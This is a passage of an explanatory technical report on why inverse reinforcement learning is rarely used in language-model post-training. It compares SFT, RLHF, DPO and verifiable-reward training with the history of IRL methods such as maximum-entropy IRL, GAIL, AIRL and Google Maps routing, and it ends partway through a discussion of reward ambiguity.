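# Why inverse reinforcement learning is nearly absent from language-model training

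## How language models are trained and what inverse reinforcement learning would add

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) teaches a machine by example. The machine infers a reward function from demonstrations of the wanted behaviour. This function gives each action a number, with higher numbers for better actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the machine to collect as much reward as it can. The method dates from around 2000 and developed in robotics and control. For years it was a leading proposal for getting machines to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is.

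Large language models are the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers who publish their methods do not train these models with inverse reinforcement learning, although it looks like a natural fit because developers own many expert answers and have no formula for a good one. They instead train the model to copy the expert answers directly. When they want a reward, they get it from people's judgments of which of two answers is better or from a program that checks the answer.

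### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs a problem with states, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write out the translation for text. The state is the text so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the next state is the old text with that token added on the end. The policy, the rule by which an agent picks its next action, is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In their example the prompt is "The color of the sky". The policy picks "is", then "blue", and a limit of two new tokens ends the episode. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

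$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

The rule for the next state is unusually friendly here. Adding a token to a text always gives the same result, and everybody knows what that result is. A roboticist who wants to find out what follows an odd movement needs a robot or a good simulator, whereas someone training a language model can just let it write and look at the outcome. Most IRL methods depend on trying out the current policy in this way, so text removes one of their traditional obstacles. (Agents complicate the picture a little: once a model calls a search engine or talks to a simulated user, part of the next state comes from outside.)

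The reward, however, is missing. The rules of Go determine who wins, but the words "is blue" don't come with a score. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that the reward for text has to come from data, even in mathematics. That seems a bit strong, since a program can compare a final answer with a known one, and this practically provides the reward for such problems, though not for medical advice or a letter of condolence.

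Practitioners often use a coarser description. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on training with human feedback, treats the whole answer as a single action that receives one score at the end. This simplifies the arithmetic, but only the finer description shows how errors build up token by token, which matters a good deal to the case for IRL.

### What each training stage consumes

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model with random initial parameters learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of unlabeled text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The objective is maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters to make the observed text as probable as possible. Seen as a decision process, pretraining is already imitation,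 with the people who wrote the text as demonstrators.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains the model on pairs of a prompt and an expert answer. The expert is a person or, increasingly, a stronger model. Roboticists call this procedure behavioural cloning.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and here the source of the reward varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the data are comparisons, judgments that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Zeng and colleagues give the case of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new date. The other advises saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Human annotators prefer the apology. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the quantity

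$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

is close to 1 on the recorded judgments, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After that the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. A KL penalty charges the policy for drifting away from the probabilities of a reference policy, usually the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons in one supervised step and skips the separate reward model.

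Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that scores responses. Zeng and colleagues reprint the scoring rule from one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. A response earns 1 point for the right format and loses 1 for the wrong one. It earns 2 more if its answer matches the known solution, loses 1.5 if it does not, and loses 2 if the program cannot find an answer. This stage needs problems with known solutions, but no human judgments of quality.

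The *RLHF Book* gives approximate data sizes for three influential recipes:

| Recipe | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | 10,000 | on 33,000 prompts | 31,000, scored by a reward model |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | 1 million | 1 million pairs | 10,000, scored by a checker |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | over 100,000 at the start, 800,000 later | reward models in the last stage | reasoning problems, until scores level off |

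Developers use far more demonstrations than in 2022, even as reinforcement learning has grown, but fewer come from people. Models such as GPT-4o generated much of Tülu 3's set, and DeepSeek took R1's mostly from the filtered output of its own earlier checkpoints.

### Inferring the reward instead of copying the answer

Suppose a developer pays physicians to answer 5,000 questions from patients. One patient asks about taking ibuprofen for back pain, and the physician asks about kidney disease and blood thinners before giving a dose.

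SFT makes each token of that answer more probable, given the physician's words before it. The model generates no text of its own during this training. The objective doesn't weight tokens by importance, so an error in the dose counts the same as an error in a conjunction.

IRL has two steps. The first is to find a reward function under which a good policy would write the physicians' answers. This requires other answers for comparison. In the practical version that Zeng and colleagues describe, these are the model's own answers to the same questions, and each update raises the reward estimate for the physicians' text and lowers it for the model's. The second step trains the model to score well on this reward, again with a KL penalty. Once the model's answers improve, the old reward estimate no longer distinguishes them from the physicians', so the two steps repeat.

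In symbols, IRL looks for reward parameters $\phi$ that solve

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi^{*}_{\phi}(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi^{*}_{\phi}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. SFT maximises the same likelihood without the condition on the right, which requires the policy to be the best possible response to some reward function. That condition introduces the normaliser $Z_\phi(x)$, which sums over every possible answer to turn scores into probabilities. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible 100-token answers, so practical methods draw samples from the model instead of computing the sum.

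Inverse reinforcement learning would mainly give a developer a way to judge the model's own text. If the model opens with a dose before asking about kidneys, SFT has given it no example of how to continue, because no physician wrote that opening. Sun and van der Schaar cite the classic analysis of this problem, which shows that a cloned policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's text can make on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, since each mistake leads to text less like the expert's. Correcting the learner on its own attempts reduces this to the order of $T\varepsilon$. For an answer of 500 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 250 mistakes and 0.5 mistakes.

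These bounds describe worst cases, however, and the better one applies to a scheme in which the expert corrects the learner's attempts, which is not quite what IRL does. Zeng and colleagues repeat the standard argument that cloning suffers from compounding errors, but they also report a recent result that weakens it. A policy that minimises the SFT loss exactly does not get worse as the task gets longer. A neural network cannot minimise the loss exactly, so the theory does not establish how large the benefit of IRL would be.

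The developer can also keep the reward function. It can score answers to questions that no physician has answered, so training can continue beyond the original 5,000. The developer can also use it to choose the best of several candidate answers when a patient asks a question, a use that Sun and van der Schaar stress. Both uses assume that the inferred reward function accurately scores answers unlike those it was inferred from.

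### Two meanings of the name

Researchers use "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) in a strict and a broad sense, and the claim that it is absent from language-model training is true only of the strict one. In the strict sense, the data are demonstrations alone. In the broad sense, IRL covers any inference of a reward from behaviour, including the choice of one answer over another. Sun and van der Schaar use the broad sense when they count RLHF and DPO as IRL methods, although their own overview of problem settings lists both under preference-based reinforcement learning, separately from IRL. Zeng and colleagues link demonstrations and comparisons mathematically. A demonstration is a choice of one answer out of all possible answers and a comparison is a choice out of two, so limiting the options to two turns the IRL likelihood into a likelihood for comparisons.

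In the broad sense, then, ChatGPT was already trained with IRL, and there is no absence to explain. (RLVR is not IRL in either sense, because a programmer writes the reward rather than inferring it.) In the strict sense, IRL is nearly absent, and Zeng and colleagues ask why existing methods learn rewards only from comparisons when they could also learn them from demonstrations. This is puzzling because developers already have demonstrations, which they bought or generated for SFT, and could reuse them without collecting new data. From here on, IRL means the strict kind unless marked as broad.

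### What developers report doing

The absence is easy to check in the recipes that developers publish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, compares two well-known recipes from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the best of its own outputs, and reinforcement learning again. Alibaba's Qwen3 went through SFT on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a fusion stage, and a more general round of reinforcement learning.

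Reports from 2026 vary the pattern without adding IRL. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes the post-training of a mathematics and search model as SFT followed by reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports training five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, with a verifier scoring the outcomes. The team then merged the copies' weights and finished with SFT on demonstrations. That last stage, which is plain imitation, used 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. Two of the smaller models also got a brief round of preference optimisation to stop them from repeating themselves.

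DeepSeek moved furthest from the older recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For tasks that no simple program can check, the company dropped the usual reward model and had the model itself grade answers against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. So one major developer no longer uses even the broad kind of IRL, in which a reward model is fitted to large numbers of human comparisons.

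DeepSeek then combined its specialist models by on-policy distillation, the method in these reports that comes closest to IRL. The student model writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities on those answers towards the specialists'. This corrects the learner on its own output, which is the main benefit IRL would offer. It doesn't require inferring a reward, because a teacher that is itself a model can give a probability for any token in any context. A human expert such as a physician can't do this, so distillation weakens the case for IRL only where the expert is a model.

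Closed developers disclose much less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covers the process after pretraining in one sentence about "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", and adds elsewhere that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written in a format for the EU's AI Act, lists data sources but no training stages. One source is work by experienced professionals that represents real knowledge work. This could well be the kind of data IRL uses, but OpenAI does not disclose how it uses the data. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment but gives no training recipe. One of these companies may have a private IRL stage, so this report seeks to explain only why IRL is nearly absent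 from the published record.

### Candidate explanations

IRL may take too much compute, because every change to the reward estimate requires more training of the policy, which is the most compute-intensive step with a large model. The inferred reward may be too ambiguous to rely on, since many different reward functions explain the same physician's answers equally well. Developers may have preferred comparisons because an annotator can pick the better of two answers faster than an expert can write one. Or plain imitation may work so well on a pretrained model that a reward inferred from the same demonstrations would add little.

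## 2000 to 2017: learning rewards from demonstrations and the cost of the inner loop

The belief that IRL takes too much compute comes from its first algorithms, most of which ran reinforcement learning to completion for each new guess at the reward. Between 2000 and 2017, researchers found ways to avoid most of this repetition, but their methods introduced new problems.

### From a linear programme to a loop

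Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms. The simplest assumes that the researcher knows which action the expert takes in every state and how each action changes the state. The long-run reward of a fixed policy is then a linear function of the unknown rewards, so requiring that no other action beat the expert's gives a list of linear inequalities. Many reward functions satisfy them, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell pick one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. A standard solver finds it in a single run, without training a policy. For problems with too many states to list, another version replaces the separate reward for each state with a weighted sum of features.

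Real demonstrations require the remaining algorithm, which works from a finite set of recorded behaviour. A physician's 5,000 answers don't show what the physician would write after every possible opening. The researcher has to generate alternative policies for comparison and estimate their value by simulation. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the method as not very practical or efficient, but still an important first step.

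Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the loop explicit. Their motivating case was highway driving. A driver trades off speed, lane, and distance from other cars, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$ of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. If $\mu(\pi)$ stands for the feature totals that a policy accumulates over time, with later steps discounted, then the policy's total reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. A learner whose feature totals match the expert's therefore earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm works towards such a match:

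1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Finding the weights is a small problem with one unknown per feature. Nearly all the computation goes into step 4. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order

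$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

for $k$ features, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a permitted error $\epsilon$. The number of states does not appear in this expression. A larger world doesn't need more rounds, but it makes every round more expensive. In their experiments the world was a grid of 128 by 128 squares, and an exact solver could go through all 16,384 of them again and again. They plotted about 30 rounds, which is to say 30 complete solutions of the reinforcement learning problem.

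Stopping the planner before it reached an optimal solution could significantly reduce performance, as Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) warn in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. A margin computed against a half-trained policy is weak evidence about the reward. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming*, avoided repeated planning by writing the whole task as one linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. But the programme has a variable for every combination of state and action, so it also only suits problems with few enough combinations to list.

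### The maximum-entropy gradient

Abbeel and Ng's method produces a policy but no probability for the expert's behaviour, which is awkward when experts disagree or make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were modelling the routes that drivers take, and their data were noisy. They assumed that people choose better behaviour more often but not always. Written for answers to a prompt, the assumption is

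$$p_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)}}{Z_\phi(x)},\qquad Z_\phi(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{\,r_\phi(x,y')}$$

so that an answer with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as probable. (This is the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$.)

Fitting the reward now means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. For one prompt, the average log-probability of the experts' answers is

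$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\log Z_\phi(x)$$

The derivative of the normaliser turns out to be an average as well:

$$\nabla_\phi\log Z_\phi(x)=\sum_{y}\frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)}}{Z_\phi(x)}\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

and subtracting it gives the maximum-entropy gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]}_{\text{expert term}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]}_{\text{policy term}}$$

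Like the update described earlier, this raises the reward for the experts' answers and lowers it for the model's, but here the model must be $p_\phi$. The fitting stops when the two averages agree.

The expert term is cheap, since it only needs the recorded answers. The policy term is the expensive one, because $p_\phi$ is no ordinary model that the developer happens to have. For any policy $\pi$,

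$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_\phi\big]+H(\pi)=\log Z_\phi-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,p_\phi\big)$$

where the entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. The left side is therefore largest when $\pi=p_\phi$. In other words, $p_\phi$ is what reinforcement learning would produce if it ran to completion on the current reward, with a bonus for entropy. The fitting problem is then

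$$\max_{\phi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r_\phi\big]-\max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi]+H(\pi)\big)\Big\}$$

with one maximisation inside another. This is nested optimisation. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classic algorithms as two loops. The inner loop approximates the best policy for a hypothesised reward. The outer loop compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and corrects the reward. Every correction changes $p_\phi$, so the inner loop has to run again. A KL penalty towards a reference policy, as in language-model training, changes none of this and merely multiplies the gradient by $1/\beta$.

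### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and experts give them with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each answer has its own reward, so the gradient for an answer is its expert frequency minus its probability under the current optimal policy. All rewards start at zero, so the policy starts out uniform. Each row of the table shows the state after a given number of updates with step size 1.

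| Updates | Policy (A, B, C) | Gradient (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.267, −0.033, −0.233 |
| 1 | 0.426, 0.316, 0.258 | 0.174, −0.016, −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.488, 0.299, 0.212 | 0.112, 0.001, −0.112 |

Experts give answer B 30 percent of the time, but the uniform policy gives it slightly more often, so the reward of B falls at first. After two updates, the policy gives B slightly less often than experts do, and the gradient changes sign.

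If the developer computes the policy term once and reuses it to save work, the gradient stays at (0.267, −0.033, −0.233). After ten updates the rewards are about (2.67, −0.33, −2.33), and a policy trained on them would give A about 95 percent of the time. The rewards keep growing in magnitude with every further update. The policy term therefore limits this growth only if the developer recomputes it as the rewards change.

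With up-to-date policy terms, the procedure settles at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same frequencies SFT would reach by counting. In general, if every answer to every prompt can have its own reward, maximum likelihood reproduces the demonstrations, and learning a reward first gains nothing. Any advantage of IRL must come from rewards that share parameters across answers and prompts, or from a finite model that cannot copy the experts exactly.

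Computing the policy term here takes only three exponentials. With real text, 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{940}$ answers, so the developer has to use samples instead. Ziebart and colleagues computed the normaliser exactly by dynamic programming, which stores the results for parts of a long calculation and combines them. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) note that this is practical only in small, discrete problems, and they call the normaliser the main computational difficulty of the maximum-entropy approach.

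### Improving the samples along with the reward

Finn and colleagues were working with robots, whose joint angles and torques vary continuously, so exact computation was out of the question for them too. Their estimate uses samples $y_j$ from some other policy $q$ and corrects for the mismatch by giving each sample the weight

$$w_j=\frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_j)}}{q(y_j\mid x)}$$

before averaging. This is correct in the long run for any $q$ that can produce every answer, but "the long run" can be very long. If $q$ drew tokens uniformly at random, practically every sample would be gibberish, and the developer would wait forever for an answer good enough to matter. The estimate works best if $q$ is already close to $p_\phi$, in which case all the weights are nearly equal. Unfortunately $p_\phi$ is the very policy that the inner loop is supposed to find.

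Guided cost learning updates the reward during a single policy-training run, instead of training a policy to completion for each reward. (Roboticists often speak of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The robot runs its current controller a few times, and the recordings join a pool of samples. The algorithm updates the reward by comparing the pool with the demonstrations, improves the controller by one limited step, and then runs the robot again. It uses the samples both to improve the controller and to estimate the policy term.

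The method worked on a real robot with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, which people gave by moving the robot's arm. It succeeded every time at placing a dish gently in a rack, while an older method that drew all its samples from a fixed distribution never did. For pouring almonds into a cup, the success rates were 84.7 percent for the new method and 10 percent for the older one. The researchers also tried writing a reward for the dish task by hand, but the resulting motion was so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

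When Finn and colleagues used the finished reward from the pouring task to train a new policy for a new cup position, it succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent when they kept updating the reward while training on the new position. They say that for complex motions the reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. On the dish task, by contrast, the saved reward worked well. A reusable reward is one of the main advantages IRL is supposed to have over imitation, so it matters that reuse had already failed in 2016 on the harder of the two tasks.

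Sampling is easier for language-model developers than for roboticists, and they can also compute $q$ in the importance weights directly, because the model gives the exact probability of each answer it writes. Finn and colleagues had to estimate the distribution behind the human demonstrations.

### GAIL replaces the inner solution with alternating steps

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a reward if the goal is only to act like the expert. They showed that if nothing restricts the reward function, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. The reward acts as a set of weights on the differences between learner and expert. Classic IRL adjusts these weights repeatedly and solves a full reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment.

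Exact matching is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, since the learner would have to avoid every situation that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise a smoother measure of difference, and they estimate it with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Let $D(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the learner. The method, which they call GAIL, looks for the solution of

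$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. In each round the learner generates new behaviour, the discriminator takes one gradient step towards better classification, and the policy takes one limited step towards behaviour with a lower $D$. Neither part is ever trained to completion before the other moves.

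In the three-answer example, while the policy is uniform, the best possible discriminator gives $D$, the probability that an answer came from the learner, as 0.36 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.77 for C. The policy therefore shifts towards A and away from C. When its probabilities reach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $D$ is 0.5 for all three answers, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid body run. On the humanoid, behavioural cloning never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried. Cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target with an arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

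"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports that GAIL needed about as many simulator samples as it had taken to train the experts by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. This finding bears most on the compute explanation, because it means that imitation with a learned reward took roughly one reinforcement learning run. Suppose such a run takes a day and fitting a reward takes 1,000 updates. Completing a full run for every reward update would take almost three years, while alternating between reward and policy updates would take about a day. A developer who does RLHF already does one run of this kind. The policies in these experiments were tiny (two layers of 100 units each), and the ratio may not be the same for a large language model, but by 2016 it was no longer necessary to complete a full run for every reward update.

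SFT still takes much less compute than either, because it needs no new samples. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce interaction, and a language-model developer would do this anyway after SFT.

### What alternating updates cost in stability

A reinforcement learning run with a fixed reward can fail, but its objective doesn't change during training. In GAIL the reward comes from a discriminator that changes whenever the policy does, so training may not progress steadily towards a solution. The same difficulty appears in a simple game where one player chooses $x$ to minimize $xy$, the other chooses $y$ to maximize it, and the solution is $x=y=0$. If the players take turns making small gradient steps, they circle the solution without ever reaching it.

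GAIL differs from this simple game, and its entropy bonus helps somewhat. But each round estimates both updates from a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise adds to the trouble. Ho and Ermon capped how far each update could move the policy, to limit the damage from any one noisy estimate. Xu and colleagues still list convergence difficulties among the obstacles to this family of methods. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues applied GAIL to language models. To reduce the instability, they started from a model already trained by maximum likelihood and added a maximum-likelihood term to the loss.

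The compute explanation would now have to rest on the number of runs GAIL needs. A single run no longer takes a multiple of the compute used by reinforcement learning, but a developer may need several full runs to find settings that work. The total is hard to estimate because the published comparisons count samples within a run and leave out failed attempts.

### Adversarial IRL recovers a reward

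GAIL leaves the developer with a policy and a discriminator that gives 0.5 to everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a discriminator is useless as a reward, even though it has just trained a good policy. Their method, AIRL, keeps the alternating updates but builds the discriminator so that a reward survives inside it:

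$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{\,f(s,a)}}{e^{\,f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $D$ is the probability that the action came from the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The policy's own probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is known, so only the function $f$ needs training. The policy receives the reward

$$\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

which is $f$ plus a bonus for actions that the policy considers improbable. On average that bonus is the entropy, so AIRL trains the policy on the maximum-entropy objective with $f$ as the reward. When the learner has caught up with the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but $f$ still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

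An earlier proposal by Finn and colleagues used the same construction for whole sequences of actions. Fu and colleagues were the first to test it, and it learned very poorly because scores for whole sequences varied too much from one sample to the next. AIRL solved this by scoring single actions. It did about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation tasks, and far better when the researchers changed the environment after learning the reward and trained a new policy there.

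To achieve that success, Fu and colleagues also had to split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate part that absorbs the effects of the particular environment. The split is necessary because many rewards explain the same behaviour, and only some of them still work in other environments. Without the split, the $f$ that AIRL finds is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. For a language model, this would be the log-probability that an ideal expert model gives to the next token, which a model after SFT already estimates.

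### A reward for every road

By 2017, IRL could train neural networks without solving the inner problem from scratch each time, but only small networks for robots and simulated bodies. The largest published application came later, and it kept the inner loop. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned what drivers want from a route. A state is a road segment, an action is a turn, and a demonstration is a trip somebody drove. The road network has about 200 million states. The team trained on 110 million trips, and their largest reward function has 360 million parameters, most of which are separate corrections for each connection in the road network.

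They count a suggested route as correct only if it matches the driver's route completely. Worldwide, accuracy for cars rose from 42.8 percent with Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 percent with IRL, a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in certain regions, the relative gain was 24.1 percent. Some corrections fixed errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned reward sent drivers through it.

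Training took about 12,000 hours of graphics-processor time, equivalent to 1.4 years on a single processor but spread over many machines, which is little computation compared with training a large language model. Barnes and colleagues reduced the inner loop's computation in several ways. They divided the world into regions with separate rewards and trained these in parallel. They merged and split points in the road network, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on quality. They also replaced part of the full maximum-entropy calculation with Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic and very fast method for finding the single best route.

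This last change shows how much accuracy depends on solving the inner problem well. The team compared several versions on car trips in nine metropolitan areas, where the hand-tuned penalties reached 42.7 percent:

| Routes considered in the inner loop | Accuracy with a separate reward per connection | Accuracy with a neural network added |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best route | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| All routes, weighted by reward | 49.2% | 50.1% |
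| All routes near the driver's path, then the best one | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Considering only the best route lowered accuracy by less than one point with the simpler reward but by more than three points with the more flexible one. The mixed version was the most accurate, and when it switched after ten steps, it trained 70 percent faster than the full calculation. Approximations that reduce the computation in the inner loop can evidently work, although a flexible reward seems to need a better approximation. Most of the improvement over the hand-tuned system came from using a larger reward function. With a simple linear reward, considering all routes gave an accuracy of only 45.2 percent.

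Google also had a practical reason to want a reward. It could compute the reward once for each connection and store it, then use fast search to find a route to anywhere, whereas a trained policy would have to choose every turn again for each combination of start and destination. Developers of language models lack this reason. They need the policy itself, because no comparable search turns a reward into a good answer.

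Scale alone did not rule out IRL, but a road network has a structure that text lacks. There are infinitely many routes between two places if one counts detours and loops, yet Barnes and colleagues could account for all of them because routes that reach the same segment share the rest of the calculation. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two answers that differ in their first token never reach the same state, and an exact method would have to follow each of them separately to the end. IRL for language models therefore has to rely on sampled answers and the alternating updates that come with them.

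## 2000 to 2026: many rewards explain the same behaviour

The other common objection to IRL is that demonstrations don't determine the reward, and a faster algorithm doesn't change that. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 to every answer to every medical question. The physicians' careful answers are then optimal, but so is gibberish, because no answer can earn more than 1. Ng and Russell treated this as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their widest-separation rule excludes constant rewards, but they offered it as a heuristic, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it to another rule.

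If comparisons determine the reward and demonstrations don't, that difference alone could explain why developers turned to comparisons. Checking this requires knowing exactly what demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward.

### Constants, shaping and scale

The maximum-entropy model rules out a reward of 1 for every answer, since experts with that reward would write gibberish as often as advice. But adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts, so the experts' answers can't reveal whether a number was added.

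Other changes move reward from one step to another. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, took an arbitrary function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. They then added the change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policy is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make the wrong policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

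For text the reason is easy to see. Answers are finite, so the discount factor $\gamma$ can be 1. In the sum over a whole answer, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If finished answers have a potential of zero, only the potential of the prompt $x$ remains:

$$\sum_t R'_t=\sum_t R_t-\Phi(x)$$

Every answer to the prompt loses the same amount, so the best answer stays the best.

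Suppose a physician asks about kidney disease and then gives a dose of ibuprofen, and the reward is 0 for the question and 2 for the dose. If the potential is 2 after the question and 0 both before it and after the dose, the shaped reward is 2 for the question and 0 for the dose. Both rewards total 2 for the full answer and fit the demonstrations equally well. They differ if the developer reuses them in a system that only writes intake questions, where the original reward gives 0 for the kidney question and the shaped reward gives 2. Adversarial IRL learns a shaped reward of this kind unless it splits the learned reward into a reward term and a shaping term. The potential in that shaped reward is roughly the expert's own expected future reward.

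The scale of the reward is also uncertain. If the expert always acts optimally, multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change its behaviour. If the expert is noisy, larger rewards with proportionally more noise predict the same behaviour. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $\beta=1$ are indistinguishable from rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with $\beta=2$. This is a fairly mild problem for language models, because developers tune the strength of the KL penalty anyway, and only the ratio of reward to penalty affects the trained policy.

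### Goals and errors

All of this assumes an expert who is either optimal or wrong only at random. But suppose a physician never asks about kidney disease late in a shift. The physician may value speed over safety in the evening, or may have the same goal all day and get tired. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a model trained on the first reward would skip the question in the evening, while a model trained on the second would always ask it.

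Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour rules out no reward function. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

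The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few more instructions produce any of these:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
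- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
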